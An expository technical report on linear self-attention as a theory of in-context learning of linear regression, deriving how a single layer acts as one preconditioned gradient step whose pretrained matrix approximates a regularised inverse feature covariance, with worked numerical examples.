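# Linear self-attention as a model of in-context learning: how pretrained weights stand in for an inverse feature covariance

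## In-context learning, linear regression and attention without softmax

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to learn a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Suppose the input is "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 5 → ?". A model that learns in context answers 15. If the next input is "1 → −2, 2 → −4, 5 → ?", the same model with the same weights answers −10. The labelled examples and the final unlabelled input form the *prompt*, and the unlabelled input is the *query*.

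In-context learning became widely known through GPT-3, a large language model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports tests in which a prompt typically held 10 to 100 examples of a task and the weights received no gradient updates. Larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones. It is hard to work out how a full language model can learn from examples with fixed weights, so much of the theory uses a simpler case in which the tasks are linear regressions and the model is a single attention layer without its softmax, called *linear self-attention*.

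### The regression set-up

In-context learning is hard to study with language, because a model that translates *chien* correctly may be recalling French from its training data rather than learning from the prompt. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) studied it with linear functions instead. For each prompt, they drew a new *task vector* $w$ of $d = 20$ random numbers. They then drew random inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ of the same length and labelled each one with the inner product $y_i = w^\top x_i$. The model receives the inputs and labels but never $w$. During *pretraining*, its weights are adjusted to reduce the average squared error of its predictions over fresh prompts. After that, the weights no longer change.

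Their model was a transformer (the architecture of today's language models) with 9.5 million parameters. Its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Least squares, the best possible method here, reaches zero error at 20 examples, where there are as many equations as unknowns. The model could not have done this well by recalling task vectors from pretraining, because even the best of the roughly 32 million it had seen would leave an error of around 0.2 on a new task. When Garg and colleagues pretrained it on only 10,000 distinct task vectors, it did about as well, although the best of those would have left an error of 0.5. So the weights must hold some procedure for regression, but the experiment could not determine which one.

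Later theory keeps this set-up but relaxes some of its assumptions. Labels may include random noise $\varepsilon_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$, so that $y_i = w^\top x_i + \varepsilon_i$. The distribution of task vectors, called the *task prior*, may vary. Garg's training inputs were *isotropic*, meaning that their features were uncorrelated and had equal variance, but later work also allows features that have different variances or correlate with one another. The papers use conflicting notation, so this report uses a single set of symbols.

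| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $d$ | number of features in an input |
| $N$, $M$ | number of labelled examples in a prompt, in pretraining and at test time |
| $T$ | number of pretraining tasks |
| $\Lambda$ | input covariance: the variances and correlations of the features in the population |
| $S$ | sample covariance: the same matrix estimated from one prompt, $\frac1N\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ |
| $b$ | the average of $y_i x_i$ over the prompt, $\frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i$ |
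| $A$ | learned matrix: the $d \times d$ matrix, formed from the pretrained weights, that decides the layer's prediction |

For a test prompt, $M$ replaces $N$ in $S$ and $b$. The inputs have mean zero, so $\Lambda$ is the expected value of $xx^\top$. The *population loss* is the expected squared error over infinitely many pretraining prompts.

### Least squares and the inverse covariance

Regression looks for a weight vector $v$ that makes the squared error on the prompt small:

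$$R(v) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (v^\top x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Expanding the square gives an expression that depends on the examples only through $S$ and $b$, apart from a constant. Its minimum is at $S^{-1}b$, the *least squares* solution. In the prompt with 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, $S$ is the average of 1 and 4, which is 2.5, and $b$ is the average of 3 and 12, which is 7.5. The solution is therefore 7.5/2.5 = 3, and the prediction for 5 is 3 × 5 = 15.

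With fewer examples than features $S$ has no inverse, and with noisy labels the exact fit chases the noise. *Ridge regression* deals with both by adding a penalty on large weights. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, recall the standard result on how large the penalty should be. If the entries of $w$ are independent Gaussians with variance $\tau^2$ and the noise is Gaussian too, the predictor with the lowest expected squared error uses the weights

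$$\left(S + \frac{\sigma^2}{N\tau^2} I\right)^{-1} b .$$

No in-context learner, whatever its architecture, can do better under that task prior. As the noise goes to zero, the formula reduces to least squares.

A single step of gradient descent takes less computation because it doesn't require inverting $S$. The gradient of $R$ at $v$ is $Sv - b$, so a step of size $\eta$ from $v = 0$ gives $\eta b$. Garg and colleagues included the average of $y_i x_i$ among their baselines, and it did far worse than the transformer, even though their inputs were isotropic.

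The problem is worse when the features have unequal variances, which a change of units is enough to cause. Suppose a label is the sum of two independent lengths in centimetres, each with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm, but the first length is recorded in millimetres. The variances are then 100 and 1, and the correct weights are $w = (0.1,\ 1)$. With a long prompt, $S$ is close to $\Lambda$, so $b \approx \Lambda w = (10,\ 1)$. A gradient step of size 0.01 gives the weights $(0.1,\ 0.01)$. The first weight is correct, but the second is a hundredth of what it should be, so the prediction almost ignores the second length, which accounts for half of the label's variance.

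A larger step size does not solve the problem. Above 0.02, the first weight overshoots its target and ends up further away than it started, so repeated steps diverge. At 0.01, the error in the second weight shrinks by one per cent per step, so it takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. The best fixed step size still needs about 230. The speed of convergence depends on the *condition number*, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is 100 here.

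Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which for this loss is $S$. One step from zero gives $S^{-1}b$, the least squares answer. In the example, multiplying $b$ by $\Lambda^{-1}$, a diagonal matrix with entries 0.01 and 1, turns $(10,\ 1)$ into $(0.1,\ 1)$. In effect, the inverse covariance puts both lengths back into the same units. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, point out that real data often comes in arbitrarily chosen coordinates, so the example is less artificial than it looks.

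Gradient descent with a matrix in place of the step size is *preconditioned gradient descent*. One such step from zero gives $Ab$. Setting $A = \eta I$ gives the plain step, and $A = S^{-1}$ gives Newton's. The most important choice for what follows is $A = \Lambda^{-1}$. A model would have to compute $S^{-1}$ afresh for every prompt, whereas $\Lambda^{-1}$ is the same for all prompts from one population, so fixed weights can store it. Using the stored inverse causes an error whenever the prompt's inputs are not typical. Suppose the population variance in the opening example is 2, but the two inputs in the prompt give 2.5. The stored inverse then leads to $7.5/2 \times 5 = 18.75$, where least squares gives 15.

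### Attention, and what theorists take out of it

A transformer works on a list of vectors, called *tokens*. In most of the theory, each token is one example, with $x_i$ stacked on top of $y_i$, and the last token is the query, with a zero in place of its label. An attention layer passes information between tokens. In the standard design, from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), learned matrices turn each token into a key, a value and a query vector. (The term "query vector" is unrelated to the prompt's query.) The rescaled inner product of one token's query vector with another token's key is a score. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, giving positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values.

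Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, write the layer before and after the simplification. With the tokens as the columns of a matrix $E$, the usual layer outputs

$$E + W^P W^V E \cdot \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W^K E)^\top W^Q E}{\rho}\right),$$

where $W^K$, $W^Q$ and $W^V$ produce the keys, query vectors and values, $W^P$ is a further output matrix and $\rho$ is a scaling constant. The linear version is

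$$E + W^{PV} E \cdot \frac{E^\top W^{KQ} E}{N}.$$

The prediction is the bottom-right entry of the result, where the input had a zero. Merging the four weight matrices into two is mostly a change of notation, because only their products affect the output. The larger simplification is omitting the softmax and the other parts of a working transformer: feed-forward networks, normalisation, and usually all but one of the heads (parallel copies of the attention computation).

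Softmax turns attention scores of 2, 0 and −1 into weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Linear attention divides each score by the number of examples and keeps its sign, so the third example's value counts negatively. This is right for linear regression, where an input that points away from the query should contribute its label with the sign reversed. A softmax average of the labels 3 and 6 lies between 3 and 6 whatever the scores are, and a fixed rescaling can only stretch it by the same factor in every prompt.

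von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how directly the linear layer fits the problem. They chose weights by hand so that one layer performs one gradient step. Starting from zero, the construction is short: keys and query vectors keep only the input part of each token, and values keep only the label, times $\eta$. In the opening prompt the scores of the two examples against the query are then 5 and 10, and their labels are 3 and 6. The products are 15 and 60, with an average of 37.5, which is $b$ times 5. The query's own token adds nothing, because its label slot holds a zero. A step size of 0.4 gives the correct 15 here, though a prompt with other inputs would need another step size.

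A single softmax head could not match the gradient step in their experiments. Two heads did much better, and the trained weights suggest that this is because the second head learned to subtract an unwanted constant. The constant appears because the exponential of a small score is roughly one plus the score.

Engineers can drop the softmax to reduce computation. As *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023) explains, replacing it with a plain mean lets the layer compute the sum of key-value products once and reuse it for every token, so computation grows only linearly with input length. For theorists, dropping the softmax makes the prediction a polynomial in the prompt's entries, with an expected error they can calculate exactly for Gaussian inputs.

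A transformer without softmax may no longer resemble a real transformer. The best evidence that it does comes from *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023), in which Ahn, Yun and colleagues trained three-layer linear transformers on regressions with five features. They found several known oddities of full-scale transformer training: the Adam optimiser beats ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the gradient noise has heavy tails, and the loss surface is badly conditioned. These findings are evidence about how such models train, but much weaker evidence about what a language model does with the examples in its prompt.

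Linear attention also did badly at pairing inputs with their labels when the two were in separate tokens. With this format, which is closer to how text arrives, von Oswald and colleagues could not train a two-layer model until they restored the softmax in the first layer. That layer then appeared to copy each label next to its input. The linear model therefore starts from a prompt in which inputs and labels are already paired. Theorists have mostly accepted this limitation, and the model was still in use in 2025. Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, gave the intuition for its solution: $b$ is roughly $\Lambda w$, so a learned matrix equal to $\Lambda^{-1}$ recovers $w$.

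### From hand-built weights to trained ones

Garg and colleagues showed in August 2022 that a transformer can learn regression in context, and by the end of that year two groups had proposed how. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer with a constant number of layers can carry out a gradient step or a ridge update for one example. When they compared trained models with textbook methods, one-layer models came closest to a single gradient step (though not very close), models with two to four layers to ridge regression, and models with eight or more to least squares. von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on regressions with ten features and found that, after a correction for scale, its weights matched the ones they had built by hand. Both groups used inputs whose features had equal variances, so a plain gradient step did not need to rescale them, and their experiments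 did not prove that training must lead to these solutions. In 2023 three papers studied what training produces. Ahn and colleagues, who posted first, worked out the minimum of the population loss for inputs with any covariance. Zhang and colleagues also proved that gradient training reaches the minimum from a suitable start. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, allowed noisy labels and nonlinear target functions. All three recovered the plain gradient step of the hand-built weights for isotropic inputs and found a preconditioned step for unequal variances.

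## How one linear attention layer becomes a regression formula with a single learned matrix

With 20 features, the two weight matrices of a linear attention layer contain 882 numbers, half of which have no effect on the prediction. In the standard regression set-up, the layer needs only the 400 entries of a single 20 by 20 matrix $A$. The derivation takes a few lines of matrix algebra and also shows what the layer cannot do.

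### Reading off one entry

Written out, the matrix of tokens is

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & \cdots & x_N & x_{\text{query}} \\ y_1 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The prediction is the bottom-right entry of $E + W^{PV}E \cdot \frac{E^\top W^{KQ}E}{N}$. That entry of $E$ itself is zero, so only the product matters. The bottom-right entry of a product depends only on the last row of its leftmost factor and the last column of its rightmost one. On the left, this leaves the last row of $W^{PV}$. On the right, it leaves $W^{KQ}$ times the query token, and the zero in that token cancels the last column of $W^{KQ}$. Write the surviving weights as

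$$\text{last row of } W^{PV} = (p^\top \;\; \alpha), \qquad \text{first } d \text{ columns of } W^{KQ} = \begin{pmatrix} K \\ q^\top \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\alpha$ is a number, $p$ and $q$ are vectors of length $d$, and $K$ is a $d \times d$ matrix. The prediction, as Zhang and colleagues write it in their own symbols, is then

$$\hat y = (p^\top \;\; \alpha)\, \frac{EE^\top}{N} \begin{pmatrix} K \\ q^\top \end{pmatrix} x_{\text{query}}.$$

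Everything the layer takes from the examples is in the middle matrix:

$$\frac{EE^\top}{N} = \begin{pmatrix} S + \frac1N x_{\text{query}}x_{\text{query}}^\top & b \\ b^\top & \frac1N\sum_i y_i^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both ingredients of least squares, $S$ and $b$, are here. Multiplying out gives four terms:

$$\hat y = \alpha\, b^\top K x_{\text{query}} + (p^\top b)(q^\top x_{\text{query}}) + p^\top\!\left(S + \tfrac1N x_{\text{query}}x_{\text{query}}^\top\right)\! K x_{\text{query}} + \alpha \left(\tfrac1N\textstyle\sum_i y_i^2\right) q^\top x_{\text{query}}.$$

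The vectors $p$ and $q$ are the *cross terms*, the weights that connect input slots with the label slot. If both are zero, only $\alpha\, b^\top K x_{\text{query}}$ remains. Transposing it gives

$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top A\, b, \qquad A = \alpha K^\top .$$

### When the cross terms can be zero

If every label in a prompt changes sign, the correct answer for the query does too. The terms that contain $b$ also change sign, but the other two do not, because one does not depend on the labels and the other depends only on their squares. In pretraining, $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, so each prompt is as likely as the same prompt with opposite labels. The sum of the two unchanging terms moves the prediction towards the right answer for one of these prompts and away from it for the other. Under squared error, the harm exceeds the benefit, and the two terms add the mean square of their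 sum to the population loss.

The remaining term, $(p^\top b)(q^\top x_{\text{query}})$, is redundant. It amounts to adding the matrix $qp^\top$ to $A$, and $K$ can already produce any matrix, so the layer loses nothing if $p$ and $q$ are zero. Ahn and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, a setting with zero cross terms attains the minimum of the population loss over all possible weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that if $p$ and $q$ start at zero, their gradients are also zero, so they stay at zero throughout training. In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023), Wu, Zou and colleagues avoid the question by fixing the relevant weights at zero and training $A$ directly.

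The argument assumes a task prior symmetric around zero. If task vectors clustered around some other point, the label-free term could help by supplying a default guess. The argument also requires the population loss, because a finite set of pretraining prompts will not contain the twin of every prompt. Letey therefore presents the short formula as a good approximation to a more general predictor.

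Papers differ on whether the sum over tokens includes the query's own token. Zhang and Wu include it, while Ahn and Mahankali leave it out, which is called masking. When $p = 0$, the choice does not affect $x_{\text{query}}^\top A b$, because the query's token contributes only $\frac1N x_{\text{query}}x_{\text{query}}^\top$ to the top-left block, which drops out. When $p$ is nonzero, including the token adds a term that is cubic in the query. Masking keeps the prediction linear in the query for any weights.

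Multiplying $W^{PV}$ by any nonzero number $c$ and dividing $W^{KQ}$ by $c$ leaves $A$, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. The weights of a trained layer and a hand-built one can therefore be meaningfully compared only after correcting for scale. Their sign also depends partly on convention. Ahn and colleagues take the negative of the bottom-right entry as the prediction, so their formulas for the weights contain an extra minus sign.

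### Least squares with a stored matrix

The layer's formula differs from least squares in one place:

$$\text{least squares: } x_{\text{query}}^\top S^{-1} b, \qquad\qquad \text{linear attention: } x_{\text{query}}^\top A\, b .$$

Pretraining fixes $A$ before the test prompt exists, so the layer adapts to a new task only through $b$. The layer has access to $S$ through the top-left block of $EE^\top/N$, but does not use it when $p = 0$.

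The product can be grouped as $x_{\text{query}}^\top (Ab)$. Here $Ab$ is the weight vector after one preconditioned gradient descent step from zero, and the layer outputs the prediction those weights make for the query. Wu and colleagues point out that every layer with zero cross terms equals one such step, and that every matrix step size corresponds to some layer. Training the layer therefore means searching for the best matrix step size.

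The layer's own calculation groups the product differently:

$$\hat y = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i \left(x_i^\top A^\top x_{\text{query}}\right).$$

The layer scores each example's input against the query and then averages the labels, weighted by the scores. It never computes a gradient or the weight vector $Ab$, so "the layer performs a step of gradient descent" correctly describes its output but not its intermediate steps. In this second reading, $A$ defines how the layer measures the similarity of two inputs.

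The prediction is also linear in the entries of $A$, since each entry $A_{jk}$ multiplies the product of the query's $j$-th feature and the $k$-th entry of $b$. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) uses this to treat the layer as a one-layer network whose input is the $d \times d$ matrix $x_{\text{query}}b^\top$. Pretraining is then a linear regression with $d^2$ unknown coefficients, in which each prompt is one data point. Most exact results on this model rely on that fact.

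### A prompt worked by hand

Take two features, the task vector $w = (2, -1)$ and no noise. The query is $(2, 1)$, so the correct answer is $4 - 1 = 3$. Suppose the population is isotropic with variance 1, and let $A$ be its inverse covariance, the identity matrix. The prompt has three examples:

| Input | Label | Score against the query | Label × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
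| (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The average of the last column is 2, so the layer predicts 2. The block matrix gives the same result. For this prompt,

$$\frac{EE^\top}{3} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

so $b = (1, 0)$, and its inner product with the query is 2.

Least squares gets the answer right. The sample covariance and its inverse are

$$S = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

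and $S^{-1}b = (2, -1)$, which is $w$. The layer's error comes from the gap between this $S$ and the identity. In these three examples the features happen to be correlated, although in the population they are not.

Storing this prompt's $S^{-1}$ as $A$ would make the layer exact for this prompt, but it could still fail on another. If the third input is changed to $(1, -1)$, whose label is 3, the features become negatively correlated and $b = (5/3, -4/3)$. The layer now predicts 5 with the stored matrix and still predicts 2 with the identity, while least squares still gives 3. To be right for every task and query in both prompts, $A$ would have to be the inverse of both sample covariances, which is impossible because they differ.

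### A layer that outputs the task vector

The formula depends on how the prompt is laid out. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, study a version in which the model outputs an estimate of the task vector instead of a label. Their tokens have extra slots for a weight vector and a constant 1, and these slots are zero in the examples. The final token contains only a current estimate $\hat w_0$ and the constant, with no query.

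The weights that training finds in this version swap the roles of scores and values. Up to a constant, the score of an example is its residual, $x_i^\top \hat w_0 - y_i$, which is the error that the current estimate makes on it. The value is $-Ax_i$, up to the inverse of the same constant. Averaging the products and adding the result to $\hat w_0$ gives

$$\hat w_1 = \hat w_0 - A\,(S\hat w_0 - b),$$

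a preconditioned gradient step from any starting point. From $\hat w_0 = 0$ it gives $Ab$, the vector that the label-predicting layer uses only implicitly. Here the layer does write the weight vector down, so it can take its own output as the next starting point and repeat the step. Javanmard and colleagues use this repetition as a model of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

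### What one layer cannot compute

Once $A$ is fixed, the label-predicting layer's output is a polynomial of degree three. Each term is the product of one entry of the query, one entry of an example's input and that example's label. Mahankali and colleagues note that even with nonzero cross terms, the layer can only be a linear or quadratic function of the $x_i$. But even with a single feature, the inverse $S^{-1}$ is $N/\sum_i x_i^2$, and no polynomial equals that ratio for all inputs.

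The prediction is therefore an average of separate contributions, and each example's contribution depends on the others only through the division by $N$. Suppose the first example in the table appears in the prompt twice. The copy adds no information, and least squares still returns $(2, -1)$. But the layer's implied weights change from $(1, 0)$ to $(1.25, 0)$, and its prediction changes from 2 to 2.5. To discount the copy, the layer would need a term that compares inputs with one another, which least squares gets from $S^{-1}$.

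Another limitation is that the layer's prediction, $x_{\text{query}}^\top A b$, is always linear in the query, even when the labels are nonlinear functions of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues show that for long prompts and $A$ close to $\Lambda^{-1}$, it approaches the best linear predictor of the labels. That predictor can be useless. For example, if the label is $(w^\top x)^2$ and the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, the expected value of $b$ is zero, because $x$ and $-x$ have the same label and their contributions cancel. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, squared labels hurt the one-step predictor more than a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) of $w^\top x$ or a change in the noise distribution did.

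Since the layer cannot compute the ideal answer, the remaining question is what training makes of the weights it has. Mahankali and colleagues answer it with a short lemma. Assume isotropic inputs with variance 1, task vectors with independent standard Gaussian entries, and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For a masked layer with any weights, let $\hat u$ be the implied weight vector, the one whose inner product with the query is the prediction. Let $\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (S + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}I)^{-1}b$ be the ridge solution for the same prompt. Then

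$$\text{population loss} = C + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat u - \hat w_{\text{ridge}} \rVert^2,$$

where $C$ does not depend on the layer's weights.

To prove this, we fix the examples and the query. Under this task prior, the expected label of the query is $\hat w_{\text{ridge}}^\top x_{\text{query}}$. The true label differs from this by an amount that can't be predicted from the prompt, and $C$ is the average square of that amount. The rest of the error is $\left((\hat u - \hat w_{\text{ridge}})^\top x_{\text{query}}\right)^2$. Its average over isotropic queries with variance 1 is the squared distance between $\hat u$ and $\hat w_{\text{ridge}}$. For inputs with a different covariance $\Lambda$, the same steps give a distance weighted by $\Lambda$, so errors in high-variance directions count more.

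By the lemma, reducing the loss is the same as moving $\hat u$ closer to the ridge solution on average over prompts, even though the training objective only compares predictions with labels. The best $A$ minimizes this average distance but cannot bring it to zero, because $\hat w_{\text{ridge}}$ contains an inverse that changes with the prompt, while $A$ is fixed.

With one feature and no noise, the best single $A$ can be smaller than the inverse of the average variance. Suppose the variance $S$ is 0.5 in half of the prompts and 1.5 in the other half. Least squares would use the inverses 2 and 0.67, but the layer has to use the same $A$ for both. Its weight is $ASw$ where the correct one is $w$, so the best $A$ minimises the average of $(0.5A - 1)^2$ and $(1.5A - 1)^2$, which gives $A = 0.8$. The inverse of the average variance is 1, and using it gives a mean squared error of 0.25 (in units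 of $w^2$), compared with 0.20 for $A = 0.8$. Raising $A$ from 0.8 to 1 reduces the error in the low-variance prompts but increases it by more in the high-variance prompts, where the layer overshoots. With Gaussian inputs, the best stored matrix is also an inverse covariance shrunk towards zero.

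## What pretraining stores: a regularised inverse covariance

In the one-feature example, the best stored value was 0.8, somewhat below the inverse variance of 1. For Gaussian inputs the best matrix has a closed form in any number of dimensions. If the entries of the task vector are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, the population loss is lowest at

$$A = \left[\left(1+\frac1N\right)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda + \sigma^2/\tau^2}{N}\, I\right]^{-1},$$

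where the trace $\operatorname{tr}\Lambda$ is the sum of the features' variances. Pretraining adds a multiple of the identity to the covariance before inverting it, much as ridge regression does with $S$. Ahn and colleagues proved the case without noise and with $\tau^2 = 1$. Wu and colleagues proved the general formula for a layer with zero cross terms and showed that no other $A$ does as well. Readers who consult the papers should note that Wu's $\Gamma$ is $A$, while the $\Gamma$ of Zhang and colleagues is its inverse. Whether gradient training finds this matrix is a separate question, which the next section takes up.

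### Deriving the matrix

The prediction is $x_{\text{query}}^\top A b$, so the loss is quadratic in $A$, and its gradient vanishes at the minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[x_{\text{query}}\left(x_{\text{query}}^\top A b - y_{\text{query}}\right) b^\top\right] = 0 .$$

The query's input is independent of the examples and of $w$, so its covariance factors out of both terms. This gives $\Lambda A\,\mathbb{E}[bb^\top] = \Lambda\,\mathbb{E}[wb^\top]$, and cancelling $\Lambda$ leaves

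$$A = \mathbb{E}[w b^\top]\left(\mathbb{E}[b b^\top]\right)^{-1}.$$

These are the coefficients of a linear regression across tasks, with $b$ as the input and the task vector $w$ as the target. $Ab$ is therefore the best estimate of $w$ that a fixed matrix can produce from $b$. The query's covariance cancels, so it does not affect $A$.

The two averages remain. Substituting the labels into $b$ gives $b = Sw + \frac1N\sum_i \varepsilon_i x_i$. The noise averages out of the first one, leaving $\mathbb{E}[wb^\top] = \tau^2\Lambda$. In the second it does not, because $b$ appears twice:

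$$\mathbb{E}[bb^\top] = \tau^2\,\mathbb{E}[S^2] + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Lambda .$$

The fourth moments enter through $\mathbb{E}[S^2]$. Multiplying out $S^2$ gives $N^2$ products of the form $x_i x_i^\top x_j x_j^\top$. In $N(N-1)$ of them the two examples are different, and the average is $\Lambda^2$. In the other $N$ an example meets itself, which gives $\lVert x_i\rVert^2 x_i x_i^\top$, an expression of degree four in one input. To average it, choose coordinates in which $\Lambda$ is diagonal with entries $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$. The fourth moment of a Gaussian is three times its squared variance, so the $j$-th diagonal entry is

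$$\mathbb{E}\Big[x_j^2\sum_k x_k^2\Big] = 3\lambda_j^2 + \lambda_j\sum_{k\neq j}\lambda_k = 2\lambda_j^2 + \lambda_j \operatorname{tr}\Lambda,$$

and the off-diagonal entries are zero by symmetry. Adding up both kinds of product gives

$$\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \left(1+\frac1N\right)\Lambda^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{N}\Lambda .$$

Substituting this into the expression for $A$ and cancelling one factor of $\Lambda$ yields the formula.

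The Gaussian assumption matters only through each feature's fourth moment, $3\lambda_j^2$. If each feature were instead an independent coin flip between $+\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ and $-\sqrt{\lambda_j}$, its fourth moment would be $\lambda_j^2$, and the factor $1 + 1/N$ would become $1 - 1/N$. With a single such feature and no noise, $A$ would be exactly $1/\lambda$, because $S$ would equal $\lambda$ in every prompt. A single Gaussian feature without noise gives $1/(\lambda(1+2/N))$ instead.

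### Why short prompts and noise shrink the matrix

Every term in the formula that separates $A$ from $\Lambda^{-1}$ has $N$ in its denominator, so $A$ tends to $\Lambda^{-1}$ as pretraining prompts grow. How quickly this happens differs between directions. Averaged over prompts, the layer's implied weights are $A\Lambda w$, and the share of $w_j$ they retain is

$$A_{jj}\lambda_j = \frac{N}{N + 1 + \operatorname{Var}(y)/(\tau^2\lambda_j)}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(y) = \tau^2\operatorname{tr}\Lambda + \sigma^2 .$$

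The quantity $\tau^2\lambda_j$ is the part of the label's variance that comes from feature $j$. If a feature accounts for a hundredth of the label's variance, the layer needs about 100 examples to retain half of that feature's weight.

The whole label variance appears here because the layer estimates each $w_j$ separately, so the effects of the other features act as noise. To estimate $w_j$, the layer averages $y_i x_{ij}$, the label times the $j$-th feature. The part of the label due to $w_j$ contributes $\lambda_j w_j$ on average. The rest of the label, both noise and the effects of other features, is multiplied by $x_{ij}$ with a random sign, so it adds only scatter.

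Ridge regression fits all the weights jointly, so it can attribute each part of a label to the feature that caused it. Its penalty under the same prior is $\sigma^2/(N\tau^2)$. The corresponding term in the layer's $A$ is $\operatorname{Var}(y)/(N\tau^2)$, which uses the label's total variance instead of the noise variance and so remains nonzero when there is no noise and the ridge penalty is zero.

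Ahn and colleagues describe the trace term as a regulariser that adapts to the amount of data, and Wu and colleagues call the result a regularised Newton step. Both descriptions are fair, but the adaptation happens in pretraining. The $N$ in the formula is the pretraining length, so a longer test prompt does not weaken the regularisation.

### Two features and twenty examples

Take $\Lambda = \operatorname{diag}(4, 1)$, prompts of 20 examples in both pretraining and testing, no noise, and $\tau^2 = 1$. The trace is 5, so the entries of $A$ are

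$$\frac{1}{1.05\times 4 + 0.25} = 0.225 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1.05 \times 1 + 0.25} = 0.769,$$

whereas the true inverse covariance has entries 0.25 and 1. Now let the task vector be $w = (1, 1)$, which gives labels with variance 5. The expected squared error splits into a part from systematic undershooting or overshooting (bias) and a part from the scatter of $S$ between prompts:

| Matrix | Bias | Scatter | Expected squared error |
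|---|---|---|---|
| learned, diag(0.225, 0.769) | 0.094 | 0.541 | 0.635 |
| exact inverse, diag(0.25, 1) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| best single step size, 0.234 times the identity | 0.601 | 0.412 | 1.01 |
| zero (always predict 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The exact inverse is unbiased but removes none of the scatter. The learned matrix adds a little bias but removes more than twice as much scatter. A single step size has to suit the first feature, which carries most of the variance, and at 0.234 it retains less than a quarter of the second weight. Least squares would make no error here, so the error of 0.635 comes entirely from using a fixed matrix.

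With prompts of two examples, the exact inverse has an error of 7.5, which is worse than always predicting zero, while the matrix learned for that length, diag(0.118, 0.25), has an error of 2.87. With 200 examples, the difference is negligible: the exact inverse has an error of 0.075 and the matrix learned for that length has 0.074. Noise shrinks the learned entries, as short prompts do. With 20 examples and $\sigma^2 = 5$, where there is as much noise as signal, they fall to 0.213 and 0.645.

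Wu and colleagues also give the cost of storing some other matrix $A'$ instead of the best one:

$$\text{extra loss} = \operatorname{tr}\left(\Lambda\,(A' - A)\,\mathbb{E}[bb^\top]\,(A'-A)^\top\right).$$

For the exact inverse in this example, the expression equals 0.115, the difference between the first two rows of the table. About 0.069 of that comes from the second feature, even though it has only a fifth of the variance, because the exact inverse differs most from the learned matrix there. The expression is also the starting point for studying how close a layer pretrained on finitely many tasks gets to the optimum.

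### The task prior is part of the matrix too

So far every direction was equally likely to matter for the labels. Suppose instead that task vectors have mean zero and covariance $C$. The derivation barely changes. The first average becomes $\mathbb{E}[wb^\top] = C\Lambda$, and the second needs $\mathbb{E}[SCS]$ in place of $\mathbb{E}[S^2]$. The same counting of products gives

$$\mathbb{E}[SCS] = \left(1+\frac1N\right)\Lambda C\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda C)}{N}\Lambda,$$

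and the best matrix is

$$A = \left[\left(1+\frac1N\right)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda C) + \sigma^2}{N}\, C^{-1}\right]^{-1}.$$

The numerator $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda C) + \sigma^2$ is again the variance of the label. Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024), in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, proved this version. (Their matrix omits the division by $N$, so $A$ is $N$ times theirs.)

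Inverting a trained layer's $A$ therefore does not, in general, recover the input covariance. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variance 1, prompts contain 20 noiseless examples, and the two entries of $w$ have variances 1.9 and 0.1. The inverse covariance is the identity, but the learned entries are 0.907 and 0.488. The second entry is smaller because the second feature usually contributes little to the labels. If it never contributed, its entry would be zero. The prior's influence disappears only as prompts get long, because the $C^{-1}$ term also shrinks like $1/N$.

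There is one family of priors for which $A$ is exactly proportional to $\Lambda^{-1}$ at every prompt length. If $C = \Lambda^{-1}$, both terms in the bracket are multiples of $\Lambda$, and

$$A = \frac{N}{N + d + 1 + \sigma^2}\,\Lambda^{-1}.$$

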